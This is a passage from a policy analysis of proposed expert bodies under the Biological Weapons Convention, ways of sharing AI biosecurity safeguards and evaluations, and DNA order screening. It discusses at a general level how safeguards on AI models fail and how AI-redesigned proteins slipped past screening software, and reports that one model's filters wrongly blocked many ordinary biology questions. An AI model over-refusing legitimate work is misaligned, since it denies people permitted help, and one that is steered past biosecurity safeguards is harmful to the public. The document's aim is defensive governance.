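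The Review Conference would set the broad themes for this work. By 21 August 2026, delegations had also agreed that the Review Group could take up any further topic the states parties approve. Without that provision, the themes chosen at the 2027 conference could have fixed the agenda until the next one, expected in 2032.

### Choosing and paying the experts

States would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee, and the Review Conference would appoint the members after consultations. Under the October 2025 draft, the conference would consider candidates' publications, professional experience and familiarity with the treaty, and choose members who cover a wide range of fields. It would also approve up to ten reserves in case a member drops out. Delegations agreed in August 2026 that states can meet informally, perhaps online, to fill a seat that falls vacant between conferences, which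 saves the cost of a formal meeting.

The delegations could not agree on how to word the requirement for a balanced membership. On 18 August, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Niger asked for experts "reflecting equitable geographical representation". It wanted to replace the phrase "with due reflection of", which required only an effort, not a result. Most speakers supported Niger, but the United States declined to join them and wanted to drop the disputed language on both geography and gender. Three days later Pakistan offered a compromise, but Spain and several other countries would not accept a weakening of the term "gender balance". According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Uganda's delegate said that his country has many outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts met to discuss them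 without people from the places affected.

Uganda's point is about the quality of the advice as well as fairness. A committee with no one who has managed an outbreak in a poor country would probably misjudge how an attack there would unfold. However, geographical balance makes it harder to include AI expertise, because the people who have built the most capable models live in a handful of countries. If the committee's 25 seats are spread evenly across the world's regions and many branches of biology, few will go to these people. Temporary groups could supply the missing expertise if states let them form quickly.

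Money affects who can take part. The states parties agreed in February 2026 to fund the Reporting Committee's members from assessed contributions, the compulsory dues each state pays. The October 2025 draft limits this funding to the costs of participation, so members would not receive a salary. Temporary groups could draw on both dues and donations. The draft makes no such provision for Review Group members' travel, so a poor country might nominate an expert it cannot afford to send. Donations already fill a similar gap. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), 33 experts from developing countries attended the August session with money from five governments and the European Union.

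### Conflicts of interest

The longest argument on 18 August was about a sentence that would require each expert to submit a statement of any activity that could affect their impartiality. The session's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, repeatedly asked whether the scientist or the nominating government should be punished if an expert failed to disclose shares in a large biological company. He saw no "teeth" in the rule unless it settled this.

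Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, replied that declaring conflicts of interest is routine in science and not meant to punish anyone. Australia argued that a declared conflict can be managed and need not keep a person off the committee. The American delegate added that the people with the most relevant experience often have a conflict, and that governments should know about it when they weigh the advice. Russia preferred to leave the matter to the nominating governments because it feared that someone might use unfounded accusations to block an expert's work. India proposed a voluntary, good-faith statement, which Panama thought would undermine the mechanism.

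The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the separate treaty on chemical weapons, has had a scientific advisory board for years, with a similar rule on conflicts of interest. Poland's delegate said that they had never seen a state abuse that rule to attack a member's impartiality, as Russia feared would happen. This is one diplomat's recollection, but Russia offered no example of such abuse.

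Disclosing conflicts of interest would matter more for AI than for most of biology. Many of the people who know what the leading models can do work for the companies that sell them, and some will hold shares in those companies. A panel that excluded these people would lack essential knowledge. If it included them without disclosing their interests, governments could not tell whether a reassurance came from someone with a product to protect. The October 2025 draft took a sensible middle course by letting the chairperson ask a member with a conflict to sit out the relevant discussion. Germany told the August session that delegations had since deleted earlier language on consequences. Delegations did not settle the matter that day, and CBW Events reported no agreement on it by the end of the week.

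### Yearly reports, and what remained open

Delegations also disagreed about how often the experts should report. Russia argued that Article XII assigns the review of scientific progress to the five-yearly Review Conference. Cuba and Iran also opposed reports to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Britain answered that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value, and Panama, Singapore and others wanted reports every year. Russia's legal argument is weak, because Article XII sets a minimum for what a review must consider and does not prevent states from receiving scientific reports between conferences.

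A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise on 19 August. The Review Group will report to the states parties annually, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering five years. The compromise also sends reports "through the Review Group", which may delay the smaller committee's findings. In the October 2025 draft, the Review Group wrote its review first and the committee then built on it. If the committee's findings must go back to the Review Group before governments see them, they may have to wait for its next annual meeting. Germany had warned of this sort of problem with the order of meetings on 18 August.

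The table shows the status of the main points when the session closed on 21 August 2026. Even the agreed text is provisional, and no state is committed to it unless the Working Group adopts its whole report.

| Subject | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Those that the Review Conference assigns, plus others that the states parties approve | Whether the broad themes need consensus |
| Membership | Appointment of the Reporting Committee by the Review Conference; a way to fill vacancies | Wording on geography and gender; whether to add "by consensus" |
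| Money | Dues for the Reporting Committee; dues and donations for temporary groups | Whether donors may include bodies that are not states parties (raised for the separate assistance fund) |
| Temporary groups | A limited life; 60 days' notice, or less if members agree | |
| Reports | Annual reports, with a five-year compilation | The role of the annual Meeting of States Parties |
| Conflicts of interest | | Whether experts must declare them, and what follows if they do not |
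| Renewal | A review by each Review Conference, which decides whether to continue the mechanism | Whether renewal needs consensus |

### The trial run in Trieste

Scientists have already rehearsed this process, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised the exercise with the US National Academies. It began in November 2023 with an online meeting, modelled on the large, open body, to narrow down the questions. A smaller group then met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024 to act as the committee.

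The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records that 38 people from 32 countries took part in the meeting, and another 20 observed online. They came from all five of the UN's regional groups. An official of the partnership chaired the meeting, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. One rapporteur worked at the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and a scientist from an American national laboratory was science adviser. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

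Three specialists briefed the participants on AI and the treaty, uses of AI in South Africa such as monitoring pests, and the risks of models that design biological molecules. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups to consider the same four questions, about how AI could help or harm international cooperation and how it could help or harm security.

They agreed that AI-enabled protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty and that a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists should examine it. They also proposed a primer for diplomats that would explain what the tools do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical substance, and suggested that AI could become a standing item on the mechanism's agenda. They noted that no one had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI, and listed benefits of the technology,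 including disease surveillance, vaccine development and the screening of DNA orders.

Trieste was an encouraging test of the method. Within four months, the two meetings narrowed a very broad subject to specific work for a smaller group. Iranian and American scientists helped to run the same meeting, and the participants informally endorsed a common report. The report showed disagreements by attributing some views, including the view that AI could have severe consequences for biosecurity, to "some experts".

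The Trieste meeting showed that scientists from very different countries can assess AI together in two days, but not that they could do so with their governments watching. The organisers invited the participants, whereas governments would nominate the members of the real bodies. No state's reputation depended on the text, and the group did not attempt recommendations, which are the part most likely to divide a committee.

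### A worked example: the AI-designed phages

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, posted a preprint on using the Evo AI models to write genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Bacteriophages like these do not infect people, and doctors may one day use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The work still interests arms control specialists because it was an early case of AI designing the whole genome of a working virus.

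Nobody currently has the task of telling the BWC's members about such a result. A country with a strong scientific service would have read the preprint within days. Any state may submit a working paper to the others, but when the August 2026 session opened on the 17th there was only one, from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. In a speech that day, eleven months after the preprint, Ambassador Meyer told delegates about recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, but they received no assessment. He may have been referring to this work or to something later.

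Suppose that the mechanism had already existed in September 2025 and followed the calendar in the October 2025 draft:

1. The Review Group would have met within 90 days of the annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, so by about mid-March 2026. It could have discussed the phages if they fell under an assigned theme or if states had approved the topic.
2. The Reporting Committee would have taken up the group's review at its two meetings later in 2026.
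3. The states parties would have received the committee's findings at their next annual meeting, in mid-December 2026, fifteen months after the preprint.

If the findings had to return to the Review Group first, as the August 2026 wording may require, that could slip into early 2027. A temporary group could be faster. The committee might have conferred online in October 2025 and recommended one, and the group could have met early in 2026 if money was available and no government objected. A single objection could have stopped it. If states had chosen to consider reports only at Review Conferences, they would have had to wait until 2027 at the earliest, and they might not have considered a discovery made just after that conference for nearly five years.

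So the mechanism would seldom be the first to report a development. It would be useful mainly for giving every government the same careful account of what the development means. For the phages, the account would explain that a skilled team did the work in a proper laboratory and that most of the designs failed. It would also consider, in general terms, how far the method might extend beyond simple viruses of bacteria. A diplomat from a country with no specialists in genome design would then have better information than headlines, and would find it hard to suspect that a rival had written it.

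The example also shows how quickly such an account goes out of date. In February 2024 the Trieste participants listed as one limit of biological design tools that protein-design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. The phages followed nineteen months later. The Stanford team used whole-genome models, a different kind of tool, so the statement was not exactly wrong. But a government that had relied on it to decide what to watch would have watched the wrong tools. The broad questions from Trieste are much less dated. This is a reason to revise statements about capabilities at least every year and to leave the longer view to the five-year compilation.

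### Two other scientific panels

Two international panels already assess AI as a whole. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at their 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, but the writers decide what the report says. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

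The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel is to publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate covers only non-military matters, which excludes states' weapons programmes but could arguably include terrorists' misuse of commercial AI.

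Both panels can work faster than the BWC mechanism could. No state can veto the text of the safety report, and the General Assembly could outvote the states that opposed the UN panel's membership. But biology is only one of many subjects for both panels, and neither has a formal link to the treaty, so no meeting of BWC members has to discuss a danger described in the safety report. The BWC's experts could save time by starting from the panels' published findings and adding what those findings lack, above all knowledge of pathogens, laboratories and the treaty.

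### Whether the experts must agree

Under the October 2025 draft, all three bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views", so members must agree to issue a report but need not agree with everything in it. Delegations are separately arguing about whether states must decide by consensus when they set themes, appoint experts or renew the mechanism. The chair put that dispute aside in August 2026.

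There are strong reasons for the experts to decide by consensus in a treaty whose members distrust one another. A government cannot credibly dismiss a finding as hostile if its own nominee has accepted it. Voting would also tempt experts to side with their regional or political blocs, and experts from small countries could be outvoted on matters they know best.

However, consensus does not make a finding true, and the search for agreed wording tends to produce vague statements. The evidence on AI and biology is especially hard to summarize in agreed wording, because computer and laboratory studies of beginners had contrasting results, and competent scientists disagree about what the contrast implies about the danger. A committee that had to settle on one sentence might write that AI "may pose risks", which would be of no use to a government. A paragraph setting out the two interpretations,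 with the evidence for each and the experiment that would decide between them, would be much more useful.

A government could also abuse recorded disagreement by pressuring its expert to dissent from every inconvenient finding, making a scientific debate look evenly split when only one of 25 members dissents. The remedy is for the panel to require reasons and evidence from dissenters and to state how many members hold each view.

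The draft's formula allows for most of this, but the members must still adopt the report by consensus, so a single expert could block it even if it included their dissent in full. A deadline would prevent this. If the members had not adopted a report by a set date, the chairperson would send it to the states parties anyway, with the objections attached. The states would lose nothing, because the reports are only advice.

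## Sharing safeguards without spreading dangerous knowledge

An expert panel working from open evidence can tell governments which AI systems deserve concern. To act on that warning, a government or company also needs to know how others test such systems, what safeguards they use and where those safeguards have failed. Some of this knowledge would also help attackers. That is a good reason to keep parts of it secret, but people can easily overextend this reasoning to justify saying nothing in any forum that includes a rival.

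### Four kinds of information

"Sharing safeguards" can mean sharing general practice, test methods, test results or known weaknesses. General practice is advice that applies to any model, such as testing it before release with its filters off as well as on. Test methods are the ways evaluators measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, and test results are what they found for a particular model. Known weaknesses are specific ways past a model's safeguards, including ones the developer has not yet fixed.

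| Information | Who gains most | What could leak | Widest suitable channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | Governments and developers with little experience | Very little | Open forum |
| Test methods | Evaluators who want comparable results | The test questions, which may be hazardous and which later models may learn | Open forum for the design; restricted group for the questions |
| Test results | Governments, buyers and other evaluators | Which model would help an attacker most, or has the weakest safeguards | Open forum for summaries; restricted group for details |
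| Known weaknesses | The developer, and others whose models have the same flaw | A working way round a safeguard | Small restricted group; intelligence channel if the source or a suspect is secret |

A short guide to the questions to ask a supplier could be very useful to a health ministry that has never commissioned a test of an AI model. It would give an attacker almost no new information, because developers already describe their general practice in system cards.

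Sharing test methods needs more care. Evaluators can publish the design of a test, including who takes part, what help participants get, how graders score the answers and what comparison the evaluators make, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial with novices. But publishing hard questions about dangerous pathogens, with correct answers attached, could give dangerous knowledge to someone who would misuse it. It also spoils the test, since the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory.

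A test result is more sensitive when anyone can download the model. Suppose a company reports that its model, with the safeguards off, outperforms experts on a difficult task. If the model runs only on the company's servers, an attacker can't get at the unguarded version and gains little from the report. If the model can be downloaded, the attacker learns which one to choose. But a hospital or university in another country may be running that model, and that country's government has a strong interest in knowing the result. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overall finding and leave out the tasks on which the model did best.

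Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, is a useful way to handle known weaknesses. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and only then publishes. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra roughly followed this practice. The public learned of the early variant's weakness only after OpenAI had supplied a corrected variant, and then only in general terms. The practice works less well for downloadable models, because a repair doesn't reach the copies people already have.

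Very little information about safeguards needs to go through an intelligence channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, which they can do without security clearances. A government needs an intelligence channel when it learns from an informant or an intercepted message that a particular group is looking for a way past a safeguard, because sharing the warning openly could expose the source.

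### The argument that wide sharing is too dangerous

Some people would keep nearly all of this information within close intelligence partnerships. Their argument has four premises:

1. Detailed knowledge of how AI could help someone cause disease, or of how safeguards fail, would help an attacker.
2. What a speaker says in a large forum will reach people who should not have it.
3. Nobody can take information back once it has spread.
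4. Defenders need the same knowledge that attackers want.

It follows, on this view, that governments should discuss safeguards only with their closest allies.

The first premise is true of details, the second is a sensible assumption for any large forum, and the third is plainly true. The argument fails mainly at the fourth. A defender setting up a testing programme needs to know that filters should be tested separately from the model, that a score means little without a comparison group, and that a test with too few participants can miss a real effect. None of this helps anyone grow a virus, so general practice and most test designs are safe to share.

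Published results that are harmless individually sometimes reveal where safeguards are weakest when read together, even if each one omits the details. This is a good reason to review a collection of documents as a whole before publishing it, and to edit it where necessary, but a poor reason to publish nothing.

Another answer to the argument is to create tiers of access, so that everyone hears the general lessons and only a small group hears the sensitive ones. This removes the second premise, that whatever one participant hears, all of them hear. The hard part is choosing the small group. If members are chosen for their political ties, the inner tier will look much like the Five Eyes plus a few companies, and other countries will reasonably see the open tier as a poor substitute. A better test is whether the recipient can act on the information. A developer should hear about a flaw in its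 own model first because it can repair it, and a government testing body can then check the repair. A foreign ministry can do neither, so it would not pass this test even if its country were a close ally.

Governments in poorer countries are likely to find the reply about fairness most persuasive. Countries without advanced AI still bear the risk, so secrecy has a drawback that the four premises leave out. That alone shows that these countries need something, but not what they need. A country that hosts no advanced models can't fix a flaw in one that runs on American servers, so a description of the flaw would be of little use. It would gain more from knowing what to demand of companies that sell there, which downloadable models its universities should handle with care, and how to prepare its hospitals. Nearly all of this information is general practice or summarised results.

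Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their safeguards secret. In its paper on the structure of the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI observed that developers may regard information about their safeguards as proprietary, and that sharing it could also create an information hazard. When a company declines to explain a safeguard, outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. One way to find out is to ask whether it would show the material to a government testing body in confidence, since a company worried only about attackers should usually agree.

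### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI held the forum's first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024. More than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They supported the project because there was no global platform for sharing good practice on AI and biology, and they wanted countries without advanced AI to help develop safeguards.

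The structure paper treated secrecy as a central problem for the forum. It expected information hazards to arise when participants discussed particular biological dangers, worrying model outputs, or the details of safeguards, and it left it to early meetings to agree on how to manage them. The paper also planned for the forum to become an independent body with its own staff within two or three years. In August 2026, NTI was still convening the forum's working groups.

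In 2025 the forum issued a public statement supported by more than 35 experts. According to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the statement warned that AI could make it easier to cause harm with biology, make the harm worse, and weaken the systems meant to protect against it. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes an especially damaging scenario in which a sophisticated attacker uses biological AI tools to design an agent more dangerous than those found in nature. NTI's own recommendations included public and private funding for safeguards research and pressure from science funders on model developers.

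The forum then took the statement to Geneva. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced a lunchtime event during that year's meeting of the BWC Working Group, with speakers including Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium. Delegates could hear a warning from Chinese and African experts as well as American ones, and nothing in it needed to be secret. But the event was outside the formal agenda, so no government had to respond.

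The forum has since produced regular horizon scans of new technology, and NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists two in 2026. The spring edition found steady but incremental progress in biological tools, and noted that AI systems that write and run code were making computational biology easier. A small expert forum can publish such an update within months because no state has to approve it, whereas the BWC's proposed advisers would take more than a year.

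#### A working group with strict rules

The forum's most relevant work on sharing safeguards began in 2026, when NTI and Concordia AI set up a group of people who test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. NTI says the group's members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and SecureBio gives technical advice. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published in August 2026, sets out the group's rules. Participation is by invitation, NTI doesn't publish the members' names, and discussions are held under the Chatham House Rule.

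The group may discuss only lawfully public information, and only at a high level. Members must not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards, the weaknesses of particular models, laboratory protocols or unpublished technical material. They must not share restricted documents even with the names removed. NTI won't ask applicants for confidential information when deciding whether to admit them.

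These rules place the group at the open end of the table above, although its meetings are private. It can exchange general practice and published test designs and results, but it can't discuss known weaknesses. An evaluator in Shanghai who finds that a common safeguard fails in Chinese would have to tell the developer or publish the finding before raising it with the group.

Published material alone gives governments reason to meet, because it causes a great deal of confusion. A test result describes a model together with its settings, tools and safeguards and the evaluators' procedure, and changing any of these can change the score. NTI gives the example of a model set to "high" reasoning effort in one test and "max" in another, a difference that reports do not always mention. A government comparing the two scores might think it was looking at two different models, or that one evaluator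 had made a mistake.

The group also wants evaluators to state what each type of study can establish. A capability test estimates what a model can do. A safeguard test shows whether particular controls held under particular conditions, so a model that refuses every question may still have the dangerous ability. What an uplift study shows depends on who took part and whether the study was large enough. None of these studies measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from a score, someone must also show that the ability would remove a real obstacle for a plausible attacker. Such statements would have helped readers of the two 2026 studies of novices, whose results seemed to conflict.

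NTI expects the group to produce a shared list of terms, a research agenda and a template for reporting results. Participants will also say how they would respond to the same hypothetical or published finding, such as by strengthening a safeguard or delaying a release. Their answers should show whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or how much danger is acceptable. Developers rarely explain in public what result would have changed their decision, so even hypothetical answers would be informative.

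The group's weakness is that it relies on published tests. Companies and government institutes keep many of their best biological tests private, so the group can't discuss or compare them. But without such strict limits, Chinese and American evaluators probably couldn't attend the same meeting, since each has to satisfy their employer and their own country's laws. Work on private tests will have to happen through other channels.

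### The network of national AI institutes

The obvious candidate for sharing safeguards is the network of government bodies that test advanced models. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members, not including China or India: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

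Unlike the AIxBio Global Forum, several of these bodies can test models before release under agreements with the developers, and their staff can handle confidential material. In principle, they could form the restricted group needed to share test questions and detailed results.

Their joint work has so far dealt with subjects other than biology. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A later exercise looked at AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects, but not biology. The British and American institutes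 included biology in a joint test of an Anthropic model, published in November 2024, but that work involved only two countries.

The languages exercise could still be useful for biology. A filter that catches a hazardous request in English may miss the same request in Swahili or Korean, and a developer in California may have nobody who would notice. Members could apply the same method to biological questions. Each institute would hold the questions in its own language, give the details to the developer, and otherwise report only how often the safeguard failed. Kenya's membership would then bring in knowledge that the larger institutes lack.

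In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and its members met in Seoul. AISI says the guidance is mainly for independent evaluators. It explains how to choose a test that suits the question, keep results comparable, get a model's best performance, keep records and find errors. The guidance is public, but it covers only general practice and test methods, so a biologist would still have to work out how to apply it to a pathogen.

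Canada's institute has gone further on what to withhold. AISI summarises its approach as "selective disclosure". Evaluators should state clearly what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive details such as datasets on chemical and biological dangers and what they have learned about getting round safeguards. The institute's reasons are to prevent misuse and to keep the tests out of training data. Its proposal is close to the four-part division used here, and comes from a government body that has to apply it.

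Governments also have their own interests in the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that its AI centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and notes that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of the centre's efforts. This is not improper, but a country outside the network may want to see the reasoning behind guidance that draws heavily on American drafts before adopting it.

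### What the AI summits and the WHO have added

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration that named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed it. In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU stated more precisely that an AI system could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and they referred to the BWC and resolution 1540. China did not sign the Seoul statement. Sixteen companies separately promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish how they would respond. Much of what now appears in system cards is based on that promise.

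Later summits drew more participants and focused on other matters. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) reports that people from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025. The declaration deals mainly with access to AI and its effects on society and the environment, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. The United States and China were both among the 86 countries that endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah (2026) reports that this declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed several voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities, but contained no concrete commitments.

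The summits' most useful contribution to biosecurity therefore came early, when the Seoul text gave governments a shared description of the danger. Company thresholds use very similar language. The text included no method for measuring "meaningfully", and evaluators have been trying to answer questions of this sort ever since.

The World Health Organization (WHO) reaches people who seldom attend AI summits. In its 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences, it advises governments, funders, publishers and laboratories on managing research that others could misuse. In 2024 it updated its guidance on laboratory biosecurity and included AI among the new technologies whose risks laboratories should reduce. Both documents are voluntary, and both are general practice in the sense used here because they were written to be shared openly. They suit a health ministry in a country with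 no AI institute, but are less useful to a company deciding how to test a model. The United States, where most such companies are based, also gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO.

### Scientists' dialogues

Leading researchers from China and the West have also met without waiting for their governments, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, among the participants. After meeting in Beijing in 2024, the group proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the BWC. It issued another statement in London in April 2026.

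A different dialogue brings together experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. A working group on AI and biology within that dialogue, which met in May 2024, produced INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*.

Both count as multilateral forums under the definition used here, although neither can bind a government. They show that experts from hostile states will sign the same warning. A red line such as the one from Beijing is easy to share because it contains no technical detail, but that also limits its use. Scientists who agree that AI must not "substantially" help a weapons designer can still disagree about which models do.

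### National and company steps that others can use

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on many attempts by scientists it had blocked from using Claude. According to Fakti.bg, these included efforts to make microorganisms more infectious and research on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's report warned other developers and governments that suspicious users may be trained scientists. The warning is valuable because much of the testing has focused on novices, and Anthropic could give it without revealing which words or patterns had led it to the accounts.

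However, the report came from one company, which chose and judged the cases. Nobody outside can tell how many of the blocked scientists were doing legitimate research. Some may have been, because safeguards block harmless requests as well as miss dangerous ones. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an August update cut these false alarms by about 85%. If companies routinely published such error rates in a common format, other developers could learn how much legitimate work a given level of caution blocks. The rates would help an attacker very little. A list of the requests that the old filters stopped and the new ones let through could help an attacker more, so it should stay with the developer and perhaps its government's testing body.

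Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The lab is a national institution, although AI minister Kanishka Narayan called it "a major new global institution" (quoted in Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The government's text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, describes an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to strengthen defences against disease. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing computing, credits for using their models, access and technical support rather than cash.

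Hindustan Times describes a second purpose for the lab, making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text mentions research on risks that AI creates, but it doesn't list testing safeguards among the lab's first tasks, and Britain already has the AI Security Institute for that. The lab is therefore more likely to share defensive tools than findings about dangerous models. This makes international cooperation easier, because a better way to spot an unusual outbreak is worth sharing with every country and helps an attacker comparatively little.

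The government says that the lab will work with partners in Britain and abroad, and that its research should help the rest of the world respond faster. That will depend on decisions the announcement leaves open, such as who may use the lab's tools and when it will publish. It would help to include foreign scientists on the advisory committee, whose membership the government has not yet announced, and to require that tools for detecting outbreaks be free to public health agencies in poorer countries. Because much of the computing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the lab should also make clear that neither company can delay publication of a finding that embarrasses it.

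### The Paris call and its public directory

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 government leaders, company executives, researchers and others, in Paris and online, to produce the Paris Call for the Security of Artificial Intelligence. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of NAAIMES. The evaluations are to focus particularly on malicious uses, including biological ones, and on loss of control over AI systems.

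Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public directory. Developers promised to inform the public of known risks and to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The signatories undertook to strengthen early warning of incidents. ABC Color's examples of these are cyber incidents and possible loss of control, so it is unclear whether a serious attempt at biological misuse would trigger a warning to other countries. The signatories will also consider creating a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

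Six states signed, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Civil society organisations also signed, as did companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Libnanews, 2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary took part, but dpa-AFX does not list their countries as signatories. China was not listed as attending. The call remains open to new supporters, but it relies on a testing network coordinated by Britain, which had not signed at that date.

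Libnanews points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the promises. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries might oversee models in different ways. A shared directory is compatible with that, because countries report in the same format but decide for themselves what to do about the results. British prime minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of his country's institute and said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which could bring the idea of a directory to China, India and Brazil.

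The directory's value for biology will depend on who decides what counts as sensitive. Developers who decide for themselves may leave out every unwelcome result, citing the dangers of biology. If governments insist on publishing everything, they may expose test questions or point attackers to the least protected model. A national institute that has seen the full results would be better placed to decide, using written rules that apply to all companies.

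The reporting template planned by the NTI working group could supply the format. It would record the evaluator's question, the model and safeguards tested, the method, the findings, their uncertainty and the decision they were meant to inform. For biology, some of those fields would hold only a summary. An institute that has to withhold a result could usually still state that a test took place, who carried it out, which version they tested and whether the developer changed its safeguards afterwards. A government in Freetown or Jakarta would then know whom to ask about a model its hospitals were using, without the entry giving instructions to an attacker.

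## Common tools for screening DNA orders and limiting access to models

A hospital may learn about a model's risks from a public directory, but the directory can't stop someone else from using that model to design something harmful, or from ordering the DNA to make it. Preventing this requires checking the order or the person placing it. These checks do far more good when many countries apply them, because a buyer refused in one country can try another.

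Countries can share software for screening DNA orders, a standard that the screening must meet, or a rule that requires it. Companies can adopt shared software without waiting for a government, but without a rule, only those that want to screen will use it. A shared standard describes what screening must include and lets each company choose its software. A shared rule makes screening compulsory, but each country has to enforce it because no international inspectors visit DNA companies. Without a shared standard, each country can also decide for itself what counts as screening under the rule.

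### What a DNA company checks

A company that screens DNA orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match only means that a trained person should look more closely. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether their work explains the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls the customer check the harder part. This is plausible because software can compare sequences quickly, but deciding whether a new company with a plain website is a real laboratory takes judgement.

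AI makes the sequence check harder too. Chan and colleagues explain that screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and that AI can produce sequences that work in a similar way but look different. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could pass the screening software in computer tests. The companies that make the software had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. This was a good example of coordinated disclosure, but a company that has never updated its software does not have the fixes and is less well protected than it thinks.

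### Shared software and a shared standard

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private firms took the first steps to prevent misuse. In 2009, several of the largest firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen orders and customers. Its members include two big Chinese suppliers, GenScript and BGI, the latter of which joined in 2017. The consortium shows that rival companies from the United States and China can follow the same protocol, but it has no authority over companies that don't join.

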